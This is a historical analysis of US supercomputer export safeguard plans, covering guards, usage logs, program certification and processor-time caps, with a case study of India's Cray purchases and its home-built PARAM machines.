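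| Who checked | Who chose, paid or employed them | What they checked | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security personnel | Buyer | Usage logs | Daily |
| Security personnel and exporter's representatives | Buyer and seller | Use of the computer and working of the safeguards | Monthly |
| Peer review group (universities and similar buyers) | Experts from the buyer's departments | Runs that exceeded a project's limits | Monthly |
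| Independent consultant | Buyer paid; both governments approved | Use of the computer and working of the safeguards | Quarterly |
| Security Staff | Buyer or its government | Physical security, procedures and technical controls | Annually |
| Visiting inspectors | US government or seller | Building, programs, user files, logs and users | At least annually, on short notice |

Three bodies managed the installation. A Steering Committee of nationals of the importing country oversaw the computer's operation. The Security Staff, chosen by the buyer or its government, made sure people at the site followed the safeguards. The Technical Consultative Committee consisted of experts from the importing country and the exporting company, including at least one employee of the exporter. It approved all accounts, kept the list of users and advised the other two bodies on security.

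None of the three had a seat reserved for a US official. It is also unclear whether the Security Staff were the same people as the security personnel in the computer room. If they were, they audited their own work each year.

A university posed a further problem because its users came from many fields. A guard could learn what a weather office's forecasting program normally looked like, but could hardly judge programs from chemistry, astronomy and engineering as well. Buyers who wanted the computer for several purposes therefore had to set up a peer review group with an expert from each department or application area that the licence covered. The group examined every request to use the computer and sent its recommendations to the Security Staff and the technical committee. It also limited the computer resources for each project and checked the results against those limits.

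These reviewers probably understood the programs better than anyone else in the system. But they were judging colleagues, and an academic who suspected a neighbouring department would have had to report it to the university's own security staff. Competition for machine time might have made some reviewers stricter.

### Banks, insurers and reservation systems

The Bureau usually offered a lighter plan to commercial buyers. To qualify, a buyer had to dedicate the computer solely to one or more of these uses:

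- financial services, such as banking and securities or commodity exchanges
- insurance
- reservation systems
- point-of-sale systems
- mailing lists for marketing
- inventory control for retail or wholesale distribution

The Bureau did not publish the reduced set of conditions, but it described one relaxation. Buyers ordinarily needed prior permission to give nationals of Tier 4 countries any access to the computer, but a commercial buyer only had to keep them from writing or changing programs on it. An airline could let an Iranian booking clerk use its reservation system to look up flights and sell seats, because the clerk could not make the computer calculate anything else.

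Goodman and colleagues likewise classed financial and commercial work as having little direct military value. But the hardware was the same, and the airline's own programmers could in principle have run other software on it. The lighter plan relied on the buyer having no reason to do so. The word "solely" excluded a bank that also rented out time for engineering work.

### What supervision cost

In 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration estimated only the burden of paperwork. It allowed an average of five minutes for each log and 30 minutes for each monthly report. At that rate, a daily usage log would take about 30 hours a year, and the monthly reports another six.

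Guarding the machine would have taken far more labour than the paperwork. If round-the-clock supervision meant having one person on duty at all times, the buyer had to staff 8,760 hours a year, enough work for nearly five people at 1,800 hours each. That is about 240 times the hours for the paperwork, excluding the exporter's representatives, the secure building and the consultant's four audits.

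The buyer paid the consultant and presumably also the security personnel, whom it employed. The Bureau did not specify who would pay the exporter's representatives. A seller could have added their salaries to the price of the computer or its maintenance, in which case the buyer paid for them too.

### Who would have reported a breach

A report of a possible violation could reach Washington in two main ways. The exporter had to tell the Bureau immediately of any information it had, and the foreign agency that had certified the plan had promised to pass on evidence of problems. The buyer and its security personnel also had to report suspicions, but only to the exporter's side and to their own government. The consultant had to audit the site but had no stated duty to send the findings to any particular recipient. If the buyer's own government was behind the misuse, detection depended mainly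 on the exporter.

The seller could lose the maintenance contract and future upgrades if it reported a customer, and the report might suggest that its own representatives had been careless. But it could lose much more if it hid a breach and the US government found out, because it also needed licences for its other customers. Goodman and colleagues believed that earlier export controls had succeeded largely because Western companies policed themselves, with reputable firms turning away suspect customers for fear of legal trouble, financial loss and bad publicity.

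That is some reason to trust the sellers, but it concerns firms deciding whether to make a sale. Once a computer was running, the company had staff in the building and a relationship with the customer to protect, and its staff could easily have treated an ambiguous log entry as a misunderstanding. No representative appears to have published an account of working at a supervised site, so there is little evidence of how they handled such entries.

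The fear of discovery also depended on inspection by someone other than the seller. But the conditions on post-shipment checks and annual inspections required the buyer to cooperate with officials of the US government "or" of the exporting company. A plan could thus meet its terms without a visit from any US government official, leaving the seller to inspect an installation that its own staff had helped to supervise.

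The consultant was more independent. The buyer paid the fee, which gave the consultant a reason to be lenient, but both governments had to approve the appointment, and a consultant who lost Washington's approval could not do the next audit. This check would have been effective if US officials read the audits closely enough to notice a poor one. In 1994, GAO found that the government did not systematically verify buyers' written assurances, so there is little reason to assume that officials read the audits that closely.

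Approval by the importing government gave less assurance where that government was weak. Goodman and colleagues doubted that Russia in 1992 could run an effective civilian control agency, because organised crime was powerful and people at every level were skirting the rules to survive. They thought an unauthorised sale of advanced technology for hard currency was quite conceivable.

They proposed a different plan for a Russian computing centre. Western officials and the manufacturer would have complete control of the machine at first. An international commission would then take over, made up of representatives of the manufacturer, a Russian monitoring agency and a Western export control body, and the principal researchers who used the computer. Russian and Western scientists would work on the same projects, so some of the people best able to recognise a suspicious program would work for neither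 the buyer nor the seller. This plan handles conflicts of interest better than the 1996 committees do, but it was only a proposal, and it would suit a shared research centre better than a company or a government office.

### What happened after a report

A violation "might constitute grounds" for suspending or ending the licence, stopping shipments of spare parts or refusing licences for more of them, but officials did not have to do any of these things. The threat was most credible against a buyer that needed the computer every day for years, such as a weather service. It would have done less to deter a buyer that wanted one important calculation, because cutting off spare parts afterwards could not take back the result.

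These sanctions also hurt the company that had reported the breach, since it could no longer sell the parts. Goodman and colleagues suggested relying more on rewards, such as adding processors, memory or software each year as long as the buyer kept to the agreement. They argued that complete control gave a buyer no chance to show good faith. Rewards would have given the buyer a continuing reason to comply, but the seller would also have had more to lose by reporting a violation, since it could lose the sale of the next upgrade.

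The conditions could also end without any finding about the buyer's conduct. The Bureau of Export Administration's February 1994 rule freed exporters and buyers from a licence's special conditions as soon as the item became eligible for a general licence. They remained responsible for earlier violations and subject to re-export rules. The same rule raised the limit for one general licence from just under 195 MTOPS to 500 MTOPS for eligible countries on its nuclear non-proliferation list. A buyer in one of those countries who had accepted guards and audits for a 300-MTOPS machine in 1992 could therefore drop them in 1994.

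If that provision still applied in January 1996, the reform of that month had a much larger effect. It would have released civilian buyers in Tier 3 from their safeguard plans if they already had machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS. The seller would also no longer have needed individual permission to send them spare parts, and the US government would have lost its main means of enforcing the plans.

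## Approved programs, use logs and limits on computing time

Guards and auditors could supervise a computer only if they knew which programs had run on it and what those programs did. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 list therefore included conditions on the computation itself. Under the strictest version, staff had to certify a program before it could use the whole machine, the operating system recorded every job, and the buyer had a monthly allowance of processor time.

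Goodman and colleagues divided such measures into "hard" controls, like password systems, which stop a user from doing something, and "soft" controls, like usage logs, which let someone find out about it. The 1992 safeguard plan had both. It required a record of how each program behaved as it ran, so that condition was at least three years older than the 1996 list.

### A weather program from first draft to daily use

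Suppose a weather office wants to run a new forecasting program on a licensed Cray, and officials have imposed every condition on the list. The steps in this example are the ones the Bureau prescribed.

A programmer first needs an account. Her request has to describe what she wants the computer for, and the office enters her name, her project and its purpose in a log of everyone with access. Security personnel decide whether she is an acceptable user under the licence. They give her a password and change it often, at unpredictable intervals.

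Once they have verified that her project fits the approved use, she can work in development mode, where she is free to write and change her program using editors, debuggers and compilers (software that turns source code into machine instructions). Security personnel can inspect the program at any time. With the exporter's representatives present, they also set limits on how much of the computer she can use.

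Limits on computing time still leave a forecaster room to test her model. If she doubles the width of the cells in all three dimensions, the model has an eighth as many cells and can use time steps about twice as long, so a test run needs only about a sixteenth of the arithmetic. The test run can reveal most errors but is too coarse for a good forecast. The limits would also hold back a weapons program, but only one that needed the whole machine. A crude weapons calculation could fit within them as easily as a coarse forecast.

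Once a program worked, the security personnel and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it conformed to the approved use. The Bureau of Export Administration did not specify how, so they could have read the source code line by line, run the program on test data, or simply accepted the office's description of it. This was a serious omission because certification was the main point at which anyone had to decide what a program was for before it ran at full scale.

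The certified program then ran in production mode. The programmer had access to all the computer's resources, but she could not alter any program or use a tool that could alter one. Any change, such as a better way to model clouds, needed approval. The rule for changes was slightly weaker than the rule for new programs. The buyer's security personnel and the representatives both had to certify a new program, but the security personnel approved changes on their own authority, while the representatives guided and watched them. A buyer with complicit security personnel might have tried to turn an approved program into something else through a series of small changes, and the representatives would have had to notice where the changes were leading.

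For each production job, the operating system recorded what the Bureau called "execution characteristics", from which staff could build a statistical profile of the program. The Bureau did not list these characteristics. Goodman and colleagues mentioned processor use and the flow of data in and out of the machine, and memory use would be another obvious choice. A forecasting program should have a very regular profile, since the office runs it at the same hours every day over the same grid. If a run took three times as long as usual, or wrote far more data to disk, staff could ask why.

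### Checks on the running computer

The daily inspection of usage logs covered at least who had used the computer, when, and for how much system time. The operating system kept a separate log of security events, such as unauthorized access attempts. The buyer had to keep the usage logs for at least a year.

Security personnel also took random samples of data. These could expose a forbidden job only if staff copied its files and someone recognised what they contained. The list set no sampling rate, though the chance of copying the relevant files depended heavily on it. If staff copied the files of one job in fifty, a user who ran one forbidden job would have a 2 percent chance of having it copied, and a user who ran fifty would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one copied (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Designers normally run a program many times with slightly different numbers, so sampling would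 have been much more likely to expose a long project than a single calculation.

The guards had strong formal powers to suspend a suspicious job and inspect its output, but using them could make a forecast too late to be useful. A guard who stopped the evening run and found nothing wrong would have had to explain the delay to the forecasters, so staff had some reason to leave doubtful jobs alone.

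Staff could apply the monthly cap without understanding the programs. The licence specified an amount of processor time, and staff needed written permission from Washington to approve requests beyond it. For example, a single-processor machine that makes two three-hour forecasts a day spends 180 hours on them in a 30-day month and is free for the other 540. Under a cap of 200 hours, the office could use only 20 of those 540 hours for anything else. A weapons team would have had to fit its work into those 20 hours, take time from the forecasts or falsify the logs.

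However, the cap limited computing time, not the amount of work done in that time. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that an improved compiler often at least doubled a program's speed on the same hardware. The office could then finish its forecasts in 90 hours and have 110 to spare unless officials lowered the cap. It would have good reason to object to a lower cap, because meteorologists can always use spare time to run forecasts on a finer grid.

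The same paper suggested limiting a computer's usefulness through its equipment. A seller could supply a fast machine with too little storage, which would leave the processor idle while it waited for data, or without good tools for displaying results. The closest condition on the 1996 list required the exporter to ship only software that supported the approved uses. Limited storage would have been harder to evade than a cap on hours, but it would have slowed the weather office's approved work as much as any misuse of its computer.

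### Outside connections and inspections

Staff at the site could not easily supervise someone who used the computer from another building. The buyer therefore could not connect it to any computer outside the computer centre without the Bureau's permission, and generally could not place terminals outside the facility. Any remote terminal that the licence did allow had to meet strict conditions:

- The terminal needed physical security equivalent to that of the main site.
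- It connected through a dedicated line and a network access controller, a device that screened the traffic.
- Staff checked the user's password and identity before giving access.
- The user could draw on only a minimal share of processor time, memory and other resources.

Data from outside had to pass through a separate processor or the access controller so that staff could examine it before it entered the computer. Terminals in the same compound were exempt. This condition would have considerably burdened a weather office, which receives observations all day. But it was one of the few conditions that applied to a program's input data, since certification covered only the program itself.

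At least once a year, on short notice, inspectors could check the logs, the users and any program that had run on the computer. They could look at source code, compiled machine code, and input and output data. But they could examine only files that were on the computer when they arrived or that staff had sampled and stored earlier. If a user had deleted the files and staff had not sampled the job, the inspectors would find only a log entry and perhaps a profile. The retention period for logs was one year, so if the inspectors came a few weeks late, the office could already have discarded the oldest ones.

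The seller's remote connection partly addressed both problems. If the US government required it, the seller could collect job profiles, security reports and logs from both modes without depending on the buyer's staff to send them, and could copy records before anyone discarded them. The connection was an exception to the rule against outside links, so the Bureau treated the connection equipment as part of the operating system and required protection against tampering.

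### A program with two uses

Weather forecasting was one of the easier uses to supervise because a weather office runs the same few programs on a fixed schedule, and the public can check its forecasts against the next day's weather.

A research institute that studies blasting in mines would have been harder to supervise. If it had a fluid-dynamics program for following shock waves through rock, metal and gas, the same program might also model part of a nuclear implosion. Goodman and colleagues ranked the modelling of liquid and gas flows in the same middle group of uses as weather prediction. They thought that this group should perhaps receive the greatest efforts to build trust, because of its economic importance.

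The institute's users cannot alter the certified program, but they have to supply new input for every problem. The input file describes each object's shape and material, and the initial pressures and speeds. A user could model a warhead instead of a quarry by changing only that file.

| Record | What it could show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage log | User, date and machine time | The problem the user was solving |
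| Job profile | A job that behaved unlike the approved program | The same program with different input |
| Source code | The equations and materials the program could handle | Which of them a user chose for a given run |
| Input data | Shapes, materials and starting conditions | Their purpose, if the user disguised them |
| Output data | The pressures and speeds the materials reached | The purpose, if civil and military values overlapped |

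A guard might see from the usage log that a new user had started working at night or that one project had doubled its hours. Either change would be a reason to ask questions, but civil researchers also work late and suddenly increase their workload.

The profile would add little in this case because the program does the same arithmetic on each cell whether the cell represents granite or uranium. Two jobs with grids of similar size would probably need similar amounts of processor time and memory. A profile would be more useful if someone ran an entirely different program, such as one for breaking codes, under the name of the approved one.

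The source code could reveal much more. A specialist who read it at certification would probably notice a routine for tracking neutrons, which a program about mines would not need. But a cautious weapons team would leave that routine out, and the general equations for shock waves would look the same whether the program was about mines or weapons.

The input and output data were the best evidence of what a program was being used for, but they were also the hardest to read. An input file is mostly columns of numbers. The user might label a metal only as "material 3", and the inspector would have to identify it from its density and other properties. He would then have to know whether anyone who studied blasting had a reason to simulate a hollow sphere of that metal.

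The 1996 list did not require anyone at the site to be able to recognise a weapons calculation. The security personnel and the company's staff decided whether to certify programs, but a Cray engineer could understand exactly how a program used the machine without knowing how a warhead works. The peer reviewers at a university were experts in their own fields, not necessarily in weapons design. The Americans best able to recognise a weapons calculation worked in the nuclear laboratories. A government inspection team could have included one of them, but no condition required it. They could not easily have trained the security personnel either, because an exact description of what to look for might have taught the buyer something about weapons design.

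Goodman and colleagues expected less misuse at centres where the programs and data were not proprietary, because more people could watch what was going on. A university might accept such openness, but a mining or oil company would object, since its survey data may be among its most valuable secrets. The buyers with the best commercial reasons for wanting a supercomputer could therefore also have good reasons to hide their input from inspectors.

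### What specialists thought the records could detect

The paper by Goodman and colleagues also contains the most direct contemporary assessment. They believed that logs and patterns of resource use were "very useful in giving a general idea" of how people used a computer, but not enough to identify the larger problem that a program was solving.

Ivan Sofronov, who co-wrote the paper, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, so he presumably knew weapons programs from the inside. He and his co-authors also argued for letting Russian centres have Western supercomputers under supervision. They therefore had an interest in presenting the supervision as effective, which makes their admission about its limits more believable. But the admission was an expert opinion, and the paper described no trial in which monitors tried to tell civil jobs from weapons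 jobs using logs and profiles.

They therefore recommended that governments relax the hard controls first as trust grew and keep the soft ones longer, so that someone could still check that the buyer was keeping to the agreement. Western managers would at first collect the logs at the site. Later the computer could send them automatically, by satellite or another link, to monitors elsewhere. The authors considered this relatively unobtrusive supervision.

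Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, described the proposal in stronger terms. He wrote that US officials would monitor detailed logs and so ensure that Russia did not divert the computers to military purposes. The original paper does not support that much confidence, because the logs it described could give officials grounds for suspicion but could not ensure that a general-purpose program had only civil uses.

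Johnston also thought that the informal controls of the 1980s had worked until the middle or end of that decade. He attributed this mainly to the difficulty of acquiring or using a supercomputer secretly, since the early machines were large and few in number and buyers needed long-term help from the seller. If he is right, the buyer's dependence on the seller may have been the main reason the controls worked, and their apparent success is poor evidence that officials could recognise misuse from computer records.

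The records were probably most useful for detecting a change from an agreed pattern of use. They would therefore have worked better for buyers with stable patterns, such as weather offices. A research institute changes its problems, methods and users all the time, so its monitors would either have raised many false alarms or learned to ignore unusual jobs.

### The standard plan of the 2000s

By 2004 most Tier 3 buyers faced only the standard plan, which had far fewer conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* lists them in full. The surviving text uses weighted teraflops, the unit that replaced MTOPS in April 2006, so the 2004 version may have differed in places.

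| Subject | 1996 list, with every condition imposed | Standard plan, text from after April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Program approval | Certification before production mode | Inspection "as necessary" |
| Usage logs | Daily inspection; kept for at least one year | Inspection as far as necessary; kept for at least two years |
| Job profiles | For every production job | Not required |
| Data sampling | Random | Not required |
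| Processor time | Monthly cap in the licence | No monthly cap, but software had to be able to limit usage |
| Remote use | With permission, under detailed technical conditions | With permission; buyer kept a record of all users |
| Inspection of programs and logs | US government or seller, at least annually and on short notice | US government, on short notice but at no fixed interval |
| Seller's staff | At the site or readily available | No requirement |

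Under the standard plan, a program could run on the whole machine before anyone had looked at it. Security personnel had to remove any program they later found to violate the licence. The plan therefore relied more on finding violations afterwards than on prior approval, and the people most likely to find them worked for the buyer.

The standard plan partly followed the order that Goodman and colleagues had recommended for relaxing controls, since it removed many hard controls and kept the logs and inspections. But it also dropped two soft controls, job profiles and data sampling. Profiles should have been easy to keep, because the operating system collected them automatically. Goodman and colleagues also wanted each relaxation to reward a buyer's good conduct, but the plan was available to new buyers who had not shown any. The Bureau did not explain the changes in its guidance. One likely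 reason is that fast computers had become more common, and companies could not keep staff beside each one.

The new plan was stricter or clearer in some respects. The two-year retention period gave inspectors more time. The buyer also signed a list of forbidden activities, including work on nuclear explosives, rockets or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and plants for chemical or biological weapons. National security work needed permission from the exporting country's government.

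The plan also defined "computational access", the kind of remote use that concerned officials, as the ability to create, load or execute a program. A forecaster who started a new run from another city would have had this access, but someone who only downloaded an existing forecast or entered a bank payment into an approved program would not.

Officials based the paperwork for remote users on how freely those users could run programs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, each remote site might need its own addendum to the plan if people there had full computational access and could run any software they liked. A large corporation whose remote offices could use only certain business programs needed just one plan, signed at the parent company or by the system administrator. The Bureau also said it would scrutinize universities, research institutes and military buyers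 more closely, especially those with remote users.

Another condition barred the buyer from increasing the computer's rated speed without permission, either by upgrading it or by combining it with others. In the guidance, officials applied the same principle to new sales. If a buyer had a system of 69,000 MTOPS and wanted to add 140,000, the exporter had to apply for a licence for a system of 209,000. Each part was below the ceiling of 190,000 MTOPS for exports without an individual licence, but the combined system was above it. This prevented buyers from avoiding the threshold by buying a system in parts, provided that the exporter knew about the older equipment.

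### The requirement in 2026

Exporters still need a safeguard plan signed by the end user when they apply for a licence to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries and parts for upgrading computers already there. In April 2006 the government moved it to Supplement No. 2 to Part 748 of the export regulations, which lists extra documents for particular applications. It remains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's official text of Part 748, current to 17 May 2026. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, has the same wording.

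The regulation refers applicants to a sample plan on the Bureau's website. The surviving version from the 2000s was apparently not updated carefully. It grants commercial buyers an exception "as described in" a supplement that the government had removed in April 2006, and its list of barred nationalities has a blank between Iran and Libya, presumably where Iraq had been.

The two paragraphs after the safeguard requirement deal with AI chips and are more recent. The official version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* dated 17 October 2024 has the safeguard paragraph but not these two. An exporter of controlled AI chips must now submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and officials will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The exporter must also state the combined processing performance of all the chips.

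Neither of the AI paragraphs mentions a safeguard plan. The older paragraph might still apply to a complete AI server if officials class it as a high-performance computer, but it doesn't specify how fast a computer must be to count as one.

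## India: one supervised Cray and one lost sale

Only one of India's two best-documented attempts to buy a Cray succeeded. A government weather centre in New Delhi got its machine in 1989 and ran it for years under American supervision. The Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bangalore, never received the machine that Cray had built for it. Officials in Washington argued for two years over how to supervise it, and India gave up waiting.

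### A computer for the monsoon

Most Indian farming depends on the summer monsoon, and in the mid-1980s the government wanted to forecast the rains up to ten days ahead. In December 1986, the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that a supercomputer could finish a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days would have passed.

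President Reagan had promised to sell India advanced technology, and the two governments had signed a memorandum on the subject in 1985. But the Soviet Union was India's chief arms supplier, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. US officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, or that India would use the computer for military work against Pakistan, an American ally.

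The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and the talks were deadlocked for about a year. In December 1986 the negotiators initialled a tentative agreement in New Delhi. The terms were secret, but the Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped both demands. People close to the talks told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed.

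Reagan accepted the agreement in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, now holds the letter, which the US ambassador delivered by hand on 25 March 1987. Two days later Reuters described Indian officials as disappointed because the United States was offering a weaker model than they had requested. India wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but the Americans offered the single-processor X-MP/14. N. Seshagiri, who ran computer development for the Indian government, had already told the Monitor that India would not pull older technology out of the "garbage pit".

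India accepted the smaller machine, but Gandhi told Reagan in an October 1987 letter, also at the National Security Archive, that he hoped for a quick upgrade. On 9 October, days before Gandhi visited Washington, the two governments signed two agreements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, one covered the $20 million sale and the other set guidelines for later American computer exports to India. A minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1988), that the Indian government had signed a purchase contract with Cray on 5 May 1988. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dates the computer's dedication to 25 March 1989, exactly two years after Reagan's letter arrived.

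It is unclear what the United States gained by insisting on the smaller model. Another minister, Natwar Singh, pointed out in the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) that the two models had identical processors, so a Soviet engineer could have learned much the same from either. The smaller machine could also run any calculation the X-MP/24 could, though a job that used both of the X-MP/24's processors would take about twice as long.

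The smaller model did leave India with less idle time. If the five-hour forecast needed both processors of an X-MP/24, a daily forecast would use 10 of that machine's 48 processor-hours and leave 38 for other work. On an X-MP/14, the same forecast would use 10 of 24 and leave 14. This benefit may have been accidental, since officials described the larger model only as too sophisticated to release.

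### Who watched the machine

Two later Indian accounts seem to contradict the belief that Washington had given way on supervision. Martin and Raghuram (1996) wrote in *Fray over Cray*, a Down To Earth magazine article, that the United States had sold the machine under strict conditions and placed it under "direct US security" until 1994. Dasgupta, a former deputy director at India's space agency, recalled in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* that a "US-appointed gatekeeper" strictly monitored who came in and what the computer was processing.

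Reagan did not list the terms in his letter to Gandhi, but he wrote that his government had reviewed the package initialled in New Delhi and found it a satisfactory basis for the sale. If the Americans did drop their two demands in December, they apparently did not revive them in the spring, though the final agreement of October 1987 may have differed from the draft.

The most likely explanation is that India refused American operators but accepted an American monitor. Operators start the jobs and keep the machine running, so a country that relies on foreign operators can lose its forecasts if they leave. A monitor only checks who is using the computer and for what. Surprise inspections would also have mattered less with a monitor in the building every day. The safeguard conditions of the 1990s similarly divided the work between the buyer's staff and the exporter's representatives.

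The gatekeeper probably worked for Cray and was not a US official. India signed a contract for system software and hardware maintenance on the same day as the purchase contract, which gave Cray a continuing reason to keep people at the weather centre. Ahmed (1997), in *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, reported that Cray still maintained the machine under the Indo-US deal, for 25 million rupees a year. An industry newsletter that Halan (1993) posted online, in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, reported an American proposal that Cray representatives "also" be placed at the Institute in Bangalore. This suggests that the weather centre already had some, although "also" could mean only that the representatives would be in addition to other safeguards.

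The supervision ended in 1994, possibly because Commerce raised the supercomputer threshold that February to 1,500 MTOPS, far above what a single-processor X-MP could do, or because the agreement ran for five years from the dedication in March 1989. Dasgupta sets his story after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which would mean the gatekeeper was still at work four years after the supervision ended. But he also dates the missile-related sanctions on the space agency to 1998, and Indian members of parliament were already debating such sanctions in May 1992. He has probably merged two periods.

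The United States seems to have cared more about whether a supercomputer would have a narrow use than about inspection rights. JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel* reported that the Technion, an Israeli technical university, had agreed to unannounced US inspections of a supercomputer at any time, but the United States was still refusing the sale. India had objected to unannounced inspections but got a machine on the assurance that it would use it only to study monsoons and other weather.

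Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, campaigned against selling supercomputers to India, but he accepted the reasoning behind this sale. In *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), he described the weather machine as "single-user, single-use". It ran one program and received one kind of data, so an audit could easily detect any other use.

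### Engineers turned away

In May 1992 the Times of India complained of "American highhandedness" at the weather centre. According to a Washington Post summary of the story (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*), the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the episode as evidence that the safeguards worked.

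Cray wanted to sell India another machine, so its opinion alone would be weak evidence. The Indian newspaper had no interest in making American safeguards look effective, though its readers were ready to hear about American bullying. That same month, the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency over a deal with the Russian firm Glavkosmos for rocket engines. In the Lok Sabha debate that followed, *Re. U.S. Sanctions Against ISRO and Glavkosmos* (1992), the opposition politician Jaswant Singh called trade and technology instruments of coercion. The newspaper may have made its tone harsher to suit the mood, but it is hard to see why it would have invented the refusal.

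The refusal to give engineers on India's Light Combat Aircraft time on the Cray is more striking because Washington was willing to help with the aircraft itself. In the letter that approved the Cray, Reagan told Gandhi that the Defense Department had identified technologies it could release for the aircraft.

The conditions also kept out civilian work. Dasgupta's agency had to turn raw radar signals from a European satellite into pictures, which took eight hours per scene on its own mainframe. He wrote that the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray. No list of refusals would show this effect of the single-use rule, because people who expected a refusal did not apply.

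However, all of these people were outsiders who asked, or thought about asking. A weather scientist with an account could have run a missile program without asking anyone, and the Times of India story contains no evidence about whether that happened. If the centre really ran only one program, the monitor had a good chance of noticing a different one, but neither government appears to have published logs or audit results that would show whether anyone ran one.

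The best available evidence on hidden use is indirect. When Milhollin argued against further sales in 1990, he accused India of threatening to break its promises about American reactors at Tarapur. He mentioned no breach at the weather centre, though one would have helped his case. But the computer had been running for less than two years, and he could have known only about a breach that someone had found. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues excluded machines under a safeguard plan from their estimates of the computing power available to countries such as India. They assumed that the safeguards held but did not test this.

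### Cray No. 1205

Cray built machine No. 1205 around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science. It was another X-MP, priced at $10 million, but it would have served a whole university.

Milhollin argued against the sale in The Washington Post (1990). The Institute's researchers were studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and one project used a computer to model how solid rocket fuel performed. India had used a solid-fuel stage from its space programme in the intermediate-range missile it launched in 1989, so he expected the results to go straight into missiles. He added in the Wisconsin Academy Review that effective inspection would be impossible because the machine would be open to the faculty in general and handle many programs and kinds of data, the reverse of his argument about the weather centre.

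Agencies in Washington were split over the pending sales to India, Brazil and Israel. In April 1990 Milhollin listed State, Commerce and the Pentagon as supporters, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Energy Department as opponents. In his winter article, he listed the Pentagon as an opponent. Either the Pentagon had changed its position or his informants disagreed.

On 13 December 1990 the White House announced that President Bush had approved several long-pending computer sales to Brazil, India and China. Fitzwater (1990) did not name the buyers but said that stringent safeguards would restrict the computers to peaceful civilian purposes. If No. 1205 was one of these sales, Bush had approved it in principle and left his officials to work out the safeguards. That would fit Auerbach's account of a two-year dispute that ended when India withdrew in December 1992.

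According to the newsletter that Halan posted, India objected to the proposal to place Cray representatives at the Institute. It had apparently accepted a monitor at the weather centre, so it did not object to all foreign supervision. India may have reacted differently because the weather centre monitor would only watch a forecast run, while a monitor at the Institute would have had some say over which of the country's leading scientists could do which research. In 1992, with the space agency under sanctions, no Indian government could easily have defended that in parliament. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs in Cray's Washington office, also blamed Indian anger at losing control over how the computer would be used.

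By March 1993, No. 1205 was in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels off, and engineers were using it to test spare parts. Its technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer. Because of the delay, the company had lost both the customer and the value of the machine.

### How fast PARAM was

By then India had its own supercomputer, PARAM, introduced in 1991 by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government-backed society in Pune. PARAM linked up to 256 small processors, each working on part of the problem and passing messages to the others, whereas a Cray relied on one or a few very fast processors. Its main component was the transputer, a microprocessor designed for such links. Dasgupta noted that the transputer was a British product and so outside the American embargo.

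Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. The comparison was almost certainly between theoretical peaks. The newsletter gave the 256-processor PARAM 8600 a reported peak of 6 gigaflops, and dividing that by 28 gives about 214 Mflops, a plausible peak for one X-MP processor. However, the prices in Auerbach's article, $10 million for a basic Cray and $350,000 for a PARAM, also differ by a factor of about 28, so he or his source may have confused the two ratios.

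Few programs come close to the peak speed of a parallel machine. If 5 percent of the work has to run on one processor at a time, 256 processors can finish the job at most about 19 times faster than one. Moving data between processors takes more time. Converting an existing program is also laborious, because someone has to decide how to divide the work.

The best comparison on a real program comes from January 1997, when C-DAC and Cray were competing to replace the weather centre's old machine. C-DAC had adapted its newer Param 9000 to run the centre's forecasting code, and Ahmed reported that its performance was "said to be" twice that of the existing Cray. He called that Cray an XMP-216, which in Cray's naming system would mean it had two processors, so India had perhaps received the upgrade that Gandhi hoped for. If it did have two, the Param 9000 performed about as well as four X-MP processors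 on weather forecasting. Even that estimate, which presumably relies on C-DAC's own figure, is far below 28.

PARAM did better on work that divides easily. Using a PARAM with only eight nodes, Dasgupta's agency cut the processing time for a satellite radar scene from eight hours to 40 minutes. The older machine was a VAX-11/780, a 1970s design much slower than any Cray, so the gain does not show that PARAM equalled the weather centre's computer. It was still an achievement, because the agency would otherwise have needed time on that computer.

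### Whether the delay created a competitor

Kjaer told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for Cray. She asked why an Indian buyer would want a Cray when it could get a cheaper machine without spending foreign currency and also help develop Indian technology. Milhollin, by contrast, said the policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

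The order of events rules out the simplest version of Kjaer's claim.

| Date | American sales | PARAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Talks on the weather Cray reach a tentative agreement; Washington offers a smaller model | Gandhi asks for a parallel-processing project |
| 1988 | India signs the contract for the weather Cray | C-DAC begins work |
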